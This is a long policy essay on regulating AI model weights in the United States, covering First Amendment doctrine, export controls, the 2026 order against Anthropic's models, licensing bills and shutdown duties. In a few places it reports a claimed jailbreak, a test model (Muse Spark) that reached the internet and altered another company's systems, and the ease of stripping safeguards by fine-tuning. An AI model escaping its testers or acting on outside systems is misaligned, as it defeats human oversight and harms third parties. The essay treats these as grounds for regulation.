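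Weights differ from source code mainly because people write source code for other people to read, whereas nobody writes or reads weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, bases the case against protection mainly on this difference. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow a short program, but even an expert cannot read a model's weights and say what they mean. People use weights mainly to run the model on a computer.

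Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because researchers learn from studying them. He uses the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make it speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object and act that can teach people something about itself.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied the argument to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argue that the bill restricted weights because of what the weights do. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

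Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. If someone publishes weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment applies, but the government can still win under the *O'Brien* test, as it did against the man who burned his draft card. Users may also have a right to run models, just as they have a right to buy video games. Rozenshtein thinks a restriction on weights would rarely violate that right, because most people use models through the cloud. This argument has looked weaker since June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, because cloud access is an adequate substitute only while the government and the developer allow it.

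Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis separates the program that runs a model, which is a set of instructions, from the weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human writing, and people decide what goes into that collection and how much influence each part has. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive. Paradis argues that the same should apply to a language model.

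Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read the weights, because they cannot read the marks on a CD-ROM either. A model can also reflect a point of view. One trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on transcripts from its liberal rival, MSNBC.

The comparison with a disc is weaker than it looks. Playing a music CD reproduces a recorded song, while a language model mostly produces text that nobody wrote, and can generate arguments for either side of a question. Paradis accepts that models abstract much further from their sources, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference relevant. Krause's opinion, written later, gives courts a reason to treat it as relevant.

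The argument about editorial choice is convincing against a law that dictates a model's opinions, such as China's requirement that AI systems follow "socialist core values". It is much less convincing against a limit on hacking ability, because skill at exploiting flaws in Chrome doesn't express an editor's point of view. Paradis also limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model gets only whatever protection scientific data get. A specialised biology model might therefore be easier to restrict than a chatbot.

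Another defence rests on the rights of people who read a model's answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that Americans have a right to receive what a model writes, even if it has no human author. Barthold relies partly on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that the government also violates this right if it puts pressure on the supplier, citing *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court rejected strict liability for a bookseller because it would have led booksellers to stock fewer books.

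Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled. Salib argues in a law review article that AI outputs are not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating through them. On this view, restrictions on AI face only the milder limits that apply to rules on tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

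Even if Barthold is right about outputs, a restriction on one model's weights leaves readers with many other models. A court would have to consider what the restriction stopped them from reading. A rule that covered only models with dangerous hacking capabilities would keep very little from them apart from help with hacking.

The case against protection is stronger for an ordinary commercial release than for a research release. Amazon published Ergo so that customers could run it, and that purpose counts against coverage under Krause's test. A research release, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle, although Kerr's padlock objection still applies.

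### Hard cases

A scientific paper that explains how to train a dangerous model is speech, even if a reader could follow it and build the model. Mark and Scher treat a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint. In a precedent from 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The First Amendment may therefore protect the instructions for training a model but not the finished model. This distinction makes some practical sense, because a reader of the instructions still has to pay for the training. If the paper includes the training code, the code would also be protected under *Junger*, while Krause would ask how readers use it.

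A small model could also fit in a book. At 500 numbers to a page, a 500-page book holds 250,000 weights, enough for a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a short reply that borrows Rozenshtein's title, Muffett predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. Encryption export rules once let Junger export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form.

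Under Krause's test, the reason for printing a model's weights matters more than the fact that they are on paper. A textbook author who prints a tiny model for students to examine is communicating with them. Kimi K3's weights would fill 5.6 billion pages, and anyone who printed them for others to scan would only be supplying the file in an inconvenient format.

A model trained to write poems has the best claim to protection of any model, because its developer chose the poems and its only product is literature. Paradis gives a similar example, a system that generates an endless episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Even on Rozenshtein's view, banning the model because of its poems would probably be unconstitutional, just as banning video games would be. But if the developer built it by fine-tuning a large general model, and it can still break into company networks, the government could restrict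 it for its hacking ability under intermediate scrutiny, as *Corley* allowed for the DVD program. A sensible rule would therefore test what the model can do, whatever its developer calls it.

### A licence that could survive review

Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected because they resemble object code more than source code. In case a court disagrees, they also treat a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, and they expect a well-designed approval system to survive. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic about regulation and argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left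 the federal government little room to regulate.

Vagle's advice is sensible, because a court could strike down a whole licensing system for lack of safeguards. Applied to weights, the *Freedman* requirements and the need for clear standards might look like this:

| Safeguard | In a licence for weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The law lists dangerous abilities and the test results that justify a refusal; a model's opinions play no part | Tests go out of date quickly |
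| A short deadline | The agency approves the release or goes to court within, say, 30 days | Thorough testing may take longer |
| Burden on the agency | The agency must prove to a judge that the model exceeds the limit | The best evidence may be secret or useful to attackers |
| A prompt court decision | Judges hear these cases ahead of others | Few judges have the technical knowledge |

Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's gun law was too vague for anyone to know which files it covered. Krause disagreed, because the law names a class of digital files and one function, programming a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. A law on weights could similarly name one measurable ability, such as completing a specified network attack without human help, which would make it much harder to challenge as vague than a ban on "unsafe" models.

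The agency would also have to apply the standards honestly. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 gives two examples of conduct that might fail even intermediate scrutiny: rejecting developers' safety certificates without reading them, and setting standards too high for anyone to meet.

If a court treated the licence as content-neutral, like a park permit, the government might not need the full *Freedman* procedure. Including it anyway would slow licensing somewhat and require some extra staff, but it would make the law harder to overturn. Mark and Scher expect administrative procedure to be a bigger obstacle than free speech, because agencies make rules slowly and AI changes fast.

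*Freedman* creates a particular problem for weights, because if the agency misses its deadline and the law lets the developer publish, nobody can recall them. Congress could instead extend the ban automatically until the agency finishes, but the *Freedman* safeguards exist to prevent such open-ended delays. A better compromise would let the agency ask a judge for a brief extension and explain why it needs one. The same problem arises if a judge suspends the whole licensing law during a lawsuit. Developers could publish their models in the meantime, and the government could not recall them even if it later won.

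## Export controls and the exception for published material

The United States already has a licensing regime that can cover AI models. Anyone sending sensitive technology abroad may need permission from the Commerce Department, which can extend this requirement to new products without a new law. In June 2026, it extended the requirement to two closed models shortly after their launch. Open weights are much harder to cover because the rules exclude most material that is already publicly available.

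### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over *dual-use* items, which are civilian products that also have uses in war, terrorism or policing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, explains how the pieces fit together. In practice an exporter has to answer four questions:

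1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover almost everything of American origin, including software and technical information, unless an exclusion applies.
2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has a code. In 4E091, the code for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.
3. Where is the item going, who will receive it, and what for? A listed item may need a licence for China and none for Canada. Even an unlisted item can need one if the recipient is on a government blacklist or plans to use it in, say, a missile.
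4. If the item needs a licence, does an exception apply? If not, the exporter must apply and wait.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer from India, this legally counts as an export to India, known as a *deemed export*. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. This weakens the common complaint, made by Graylin and Rosenwasser, that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. They say up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many of those people have presumably become citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban would not affect.

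BIS can also bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, informing it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The letter can be confidential and takes effect at once. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS has increasingly used such letters, including to restrict Nvidia's sales to China in 2025.

### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes unclassified software and technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Its examples include library books, talks at open conferences and files on public websites. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this *published exclusion* as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The exclusion is also practical, because requiring a licence to send someone in China a file that anyone in China can download would achieve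 nothing.

Under the exclusion, the weights of an ordinary open-weight release are outside the regulations once anyone can download them from Hugging Face. This is true however dangerous the model is, because the exclusion depends only on who can get the file. It applies whether the weights are "software" or "technology", since it covers both.

Some releases are only partly open, however. For an American developer, the exclusion would probably apply as follows:

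| Form of release | Published? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free download under the MIT licence | Yes | Anyone can get the file and pass it on |
| Free download, but large hosts must sign a commercial agreement, as with Kimi K3 | Probably | The condition limits some commercial uses, and the public can still get the file |
| Download only after the developer approves each applicant | Doubtful | The developer chooses who gets the file |
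| Weights sent to research partners under a confidentiality agreement | No | The partners may not pass them on |
| Access through an API | No | Customers never receive the weights |

European law similarly excludes software and technology "in the public domain" from export controls, and copyright restrictions alone do not disqualify an item.

The American exclusion for published material has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations until its publisher meets certain conditions. Since 2020, the same has been true of files posted online that are ready for 3D printing a gun. The Commerce Department could follow these precedents and write a third exception for model weights.

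### What happened with encryption

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. American law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting it without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

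The government relaxed its controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. (Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try.) In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

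That notification rule still applies, but since 2021 it has covered only encryption source code that uses non-standard cryptography. A person who publishes such code must email its web address, or a copy, to BIS and the National Security Agency. The publisher does not need to wait for an answer.

Export controls on copyable files did little to stop PGP, a free program, but they had a large effect on companies. Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, gave Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995, a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in eight days. The weak versions also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using export-grade encryption, which remained in their software.

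Competition probably did as much as copying to defeat the policy. Anyone with the right training could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and in 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreigners could therefore buy strong encryption at home, even though Americans needed a licence to export it.

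Leading models are harder to reproduce than encryption software. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, whereas training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and only a few companies can do it. If none of them published models above a certain level of ability, no volunteer could quickly reproduce one. Controlling the first publication could therefore achieve more for weights than it did for encryption. But publication also gives more away, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of expensive training for free.

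After publication, the difference mostly disappears, because people can copy weights as freely as they copied PGP. Some of the few companies able to train such models are Chinese, so an American licence requirement has the same weakness as in 1999, though there are now far fewer foreign suppliers.

### The rule of January 2025

The first American export control on model weights was part of the AI diffusion rule, a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It created entry 4E091 on the control list, which the law firm Perkins Coie summarises as covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, subject to exceptions.

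Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), explains that the count of training operations included later training such as fine-tuning. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and would have needed to check whether it could send the weights abroad.

The entry left out published weights. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in India, but could publish them to the whole world without one. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox and complains that it left most open development uncontrolled. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical justification that nobody can contain weights after publication.

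Reddie's point justifies not controlling copies after a release, but if anything it is a reason to examine the release itself more carefully. The better defence of the 2025 rule is that it aimed at theft and private transfers of the most valuable models, which few developers would give away just to avoid a licence application.

The rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Accounts differ on the status of 4E091. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Reddie describes the entry as unenforced, as does the policy analyst Chris McGuire in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the entry is still in the regulations, a later administration could revive it by announcing that it will enforce it. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested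 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten months later, the same administration restricted two closed models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times (2026). The letter expressly included deemed exports.

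Lutnick did not explain the danger. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have *jailbroken* Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Reddie traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says it concerned Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) played down the finding. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also do.

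Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign, and serving even one foreign student in Boston could have been a violation. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. So did the European Union, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos only days before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

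The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

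Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the order pushed customers towards open models from China. They point out that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2, released the day after the order, as free of borders, and that the Japanese company Sakana promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, so the order can have affected only when GLM-5.2 was released and how it was advertised. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter also began growing long before June. Still, the order gave foreign customers a good reason to want their own copy of a model, which nobody else can switch off.

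### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lawyers doubted from the start that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the regulations, which deals with military intelligence. Harvard Law Review finds the second ground odd, because section 744.22 concerns particular countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered every foreigner in the world.

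The more basic problem is that a deemed export requires a *release* of technology or source code, but a customer of Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code. The essay adds that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The Commerce Department's best reply is that if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation, then access to the answers transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to working backwards from object code to source code, which engineers can do with enough effort. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. This seems a strong response for users inside the United States, since the regulations already accept that kind of leak.

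The department could also have argued that some individual answers are controlled technology. An article in Just Security argued that today's models can probably generate technical information that export rules restrict, whatever happens to the weights. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal authority "plausible".

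Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published material, because so many people had access to Fable 5. That argument looks weak, because the public could use the model but nobody outside the company could obtain or share its weights.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left unsettled whether export law covers hosted access. But the Harvard essay accepts that a company that sends the weights themselves to a foreigner is probably releasing technology. Export law therefore applies most clearly to private transfers of secret weights, and it barely applies to weights that are already public.

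### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few parties control something that everyone else needs. Whether Khawam is right depends on how many chokepoints remain. The current rules suggest four candidates.

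The best target for export controls is a model's weights before release. Only a few companies hold them, and a licence requirement can cover private transfers and access by foreign staff. It can also give the authorities a reason to demand better protection against theft. The requirement works only for American developers, and only while they keep the weights secret.

Export controls can still cover private improvements to a public model. Suppose a company in Texas downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, fine-tunes it to attack power stations and keeps the result to itself. The new weights are unpublished and in the United States, so the regulations cover them, and BIS could require a licence before the company sells them abroad. If the company publishes them, the exclusion applies to them too.

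Hosting is a weaker candidate for control because it is doubtful whether access counts as an export. Controlling it would also do little to restrict open models, since a foreign customer who loses access to an American host can use a foreign one or download the file. The remaining candidate is chips, which large models need and only a few companies make. Chip controls can slow the training of new models and make large published ones more expensive to run, but they do not make published files secret again.

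Under what Cremean calls the foreign direct product rule, American export regulations can also cover foreign items made with certain American technology. The United States might try to use this rule against a Chinese model trained on American chips. It would have to act before the developer published the weights, because the exclusion for published material also covers foreign files.

Khawam's claim therefore seems right, but modest. Controls can protect secrets and raise costs, but can do little about the strongest open models of December 2026, which are already public and come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, draws a different conclusion from China's lead and wants the United States to make safer open models of its own a national priority.

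### A laboratory about to upload its weights

Suppose a laboratory in California has trained a model that is better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, and plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face.

On Monday the weights are only on the laboratory's own machines. They are unpublished American technology, so the regulations cover them. But because 4E091 is not being enforced, no active entry on the control list seems to apply to them. The laboratory can let its foreign engineers work on the file and send it to most countries without a licence. The laboratory is still not allowed to send it to a weapons programme in China.

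If nothing happens before Friday, the laboratory can upload the file without asking anyone. It does not have to send an email, as the publisher of an unusual encryption program would, so the Commerce Department might learn about the model from the laboratory's announcement. The Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new models in the summer of 2026, but American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

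If the department does find out and sends a letter like Anthropic's on Thursday, the laboratory can argue that the regulations list posting a file on a public website as an example of publishing, so the upload never exports a controlled item. The department can argue that the weights are still unpublished when the laboratory sends them, and that otherwise any exporter could avoid needing a licence by giving its technology to everybody.

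The laboratory has the better reading. If the department could already stop people from publishing, it would hardly have needed special exceptions for encryption and gun files. The laboratory could also object that the letter is a prior restraint on speech, though it is uncertain whether that claim would succeed for weights. But few executives would test either argument on Friday morning, because a wilful violation of the 2018 act is punishable by up to twenty years in prison. Anthropic disagreed with its letter and complied the same day. The laboratory would probably wait and perhaps sue, so even a legally weak letter could delay the release by weeks.

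A letter that arrives after a file is published is too late, because the regulations no longer cover the file and people who have already downloaded it can share it with anyone.

A government that wanted a more reliable power could amend section 734.7 so that weights above some level of ability stayed under control even when published. Just Security published the objection that such controls would destroy open access by requiring developers to check who their customers are. This is correct for public downloads, because a developer cannot let every American copy a file while keeping it from foreigners. The export rule would therefore in effect ban open release in the United States as well.

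According to Cremean, the 2018 act also requires officials to consider three things before they put lasting controls on an emerging technology: how far foreign countries have developed it, how the controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. Cremean concludes that controls on AI software would have limited effect. This is clearly right for a model no better than K3.1 Pro, since foreigners can already download an equivalent. The California laboratory's model is a harder case, because on Thursday nobody else has published anything as good. Officials would need to estimate how soon a foreign developer will. Tech Policy Press also points out that the government has no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

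## Approval before release and the power to shut down

Under the export rules, a laboratory can publish its weights unless an official intervenes in time. A licensing regime instead forbids release until an authority has approved the model. OpenAI advocated licensing for the most powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but American politics then turned against strict regulation. The idea returned in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. By early December, members of Congress had put forward several proposals that would let the government stop a dangerous model, though none had become law.

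### Licensing and weaker kinds of oversight

People often confuse licensing with four weaker kinds of rule:

- *Registration* requires a developer to tell an authority that a model exists. The email that publishers of non-standard encryption code must send to the government works this way.
- *Disclosure* requires a developer to publish information, such as its safety plan. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.
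- An *audit* brings in an outsider to check the developer's work. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 combined independent audits with duties that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- An *emergency block* lets the government stop a particular model that meets some test of danger.

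Under all four, the release goes ahead if the authority does nothing. Under a licensing regime, it does not.

For a closed model, approval before release and the power to shut down differ mostly in timing, because a government can still stop the model after launch, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. A government's last chance to control the weights of an open model is before they are released.

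Approval before release can prevent much more damage when a model's weights are published than when the model is closed, as a calculation with made-up figures shows. Suppose that one new model in twenty is dangerous, and that without an approval process the danger is discovered three months after release. A dangerous model does $100 million of damage for each month it is available, while a safe one brings $4 million of benefits a month. An approval process that takes three months and always finds the danger costs 0.95 × 3 × $4 million, or $11.4 million, in lost benefits on average per model reviewed. For a closed model, it prevents 0.05 × 3 × $100 million, or $15 million, of damage, because the developer would have withdrawn a dangerous model after three months anyway. A dangerous model with published weights goes on doing damage until better free models make it irrelevant. If that takes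 a year, approval prevents 0.05 × 12 × $100 million, or $60 million, of damage.

The result changes if only one model in 200 is dangerous. Approval then prevents $6 million of damage from open releases but costs nearly $12 million. Much of the dispute over licensing is about how common dangerous models are and whether examiners can recognise them.

### The texts before Congress

The three main proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In the same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's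 revised FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October.

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights, but the general design of each text largely determines how it would affect them:

| Text | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | Timing | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, with tests by independent organisations | The developer has no approval | Before release | The weights stay private until approval |
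| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the companies | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests before use inside or outside the company, plus emergency orders | The government can stop an upload in time |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, with tests by independent organisations | The model is dangerous, but no binding federal safety standards define this | No general approval | The government has to act before the upload |
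| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a fixed level | No general approval; an order can stop release or use | The court has to rule before the upload |

Of these, only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act draft comes close, since it would require models to meet government safety standards. But most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to eight months, so by then anyone could probably download open models as capable as today's best closed ones. The emergency power would start almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a targeted power for "a serious and immediate danger".

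Other members of Congress have similar ideas. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

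All of these designs depend on the people who run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. A staff shortage would delay harmless models under the MONITOR Act, but it would let dangerous ones through under a design that only gives a power to block releases.

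A licence for open weights also has to specify how altered versions are treated. Requiring separate approval for every fine-tuned copy would leave the regulator with thousands of applications, many from hobbyists. But if no copies needed approval, somebody could train an approved model to attack power stations and publish the result. The most workable answer is for examiners to fine-tune the original model the way an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to approve the release only if the worst version is still acceptable. The approval could then cover all versions that need little extra training, and only someone who trained the model much further would have to apply again.

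### Anthropic's draft and the word "imminent"

In June 2026 Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). The draft bill it later took to Congress would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Independent evaluators would periodically examine each laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

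The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

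For a closed model, it can be reasonable to wait until a risk is imminent, because the developer can still switch the model off. For open weights, requiring an imminent risk could make the power nearly useless. Perhaps nobody is planning an attack on the day the weights are uploaded, but six months later somebody strips out the safeguards and starts preparing one. The risk is then imminent, and no court can recall the file. A judge might accept that the upload itself creates an imminent risk, but the developer's lawyers would have a good argument against that reading. The draft's language about a model evading its developer's controls also fits open weights poorly, because a developer who publishes weights has hardly any controls to evade.

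Requiring a court order has a serious purpose, because it would make it much harder to stop a model with an unexplained letter, as the Commerce Department did in June. Hashim still sees the draft as the work of a company mainly protecting itself from a capricious government. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other objections.

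Congress could still leave the decision to a judge but require a short waiting period before each upload of open weights, during which the department could go to court to block the release. *Freedman* requires film censors to follow much the same procedure.

### What the administration does now

No statute requires approval, but the Trump administration already runs something close to an approval system for closed models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The administration's safety review is officially voluntary. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate has to fear export controls or another penalty. The White House's AI task force, known as the SI Force, has also given leading developers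 until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

MacCarthy, writing in August, attributes the review's apparent exemption for open-weight models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese models. Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) reports that more than 250 organisations signed an open letter defending open weights that summer. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it was published, but Anthropic had still not signed in late July, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

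MacCarthy's best example against the exclusion is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from tests for that reason alone.

The review should measure what an open model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. A common objection is that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but the ease of removing them is a reason for a tougher test. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is, like Gomes's, that closed models share this weakness, although their developers can at least respond.

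The exemption probably does little harm while the best American open models are weaker than K3.1 Pro, but it would become a serious gap if an American laboratory published a model as capable as the best closed ones.

### Duties to shut down, recall and monitor

Safety proposals often assume that a developer can govern what happens to its product after release, as Slater observes. Several common duties rest on this assumption:

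| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Publisher of weights | A version that the publisher could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | Switches off its servers | Can switch off only its own copies | Keep an off-switch for its own service |
| Recall the model | Closes customers' access | Can delete its download page | Ask repositories and large hosts to remove the file |
| Monitor use | Reads logs and closes accounts | Sees nothing of private use | Collect and investigate reports of misuse |
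| Correct faults | Changes the model for everyone | Can only offer a new version | Publish a safer version and warn known hosts |

Developers cannot easily build reliable shutdown controls into open-weight models. A developer can supply a program that contacts a server for permission before it runs the model, but users can run the same weights with a different program. The developer can also train the model to refuse to work without a valid code, but someone else can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning.

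California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The definition covered only model training and any copies or altered versions "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to be able to stop its own service, but would not have broken the law if someone else's copy kept running. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had narrowed the duty after open-source developers objected to an earlier version.

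The bill let developers release models without official approval, so it was not a licensing regime. But it forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to take reasonable care over altered versions of their models, including many fine-tuned by others. Publishers of weights disliked this duty even after the shutdown duty was no longer a problem for them, because they could not know what others would do with their models.

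A 2024 letter attributed to Anthropic, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the bill should rely less on prevention and more on punishing companies for actual catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones in sensitive uses might be just as dangerous.

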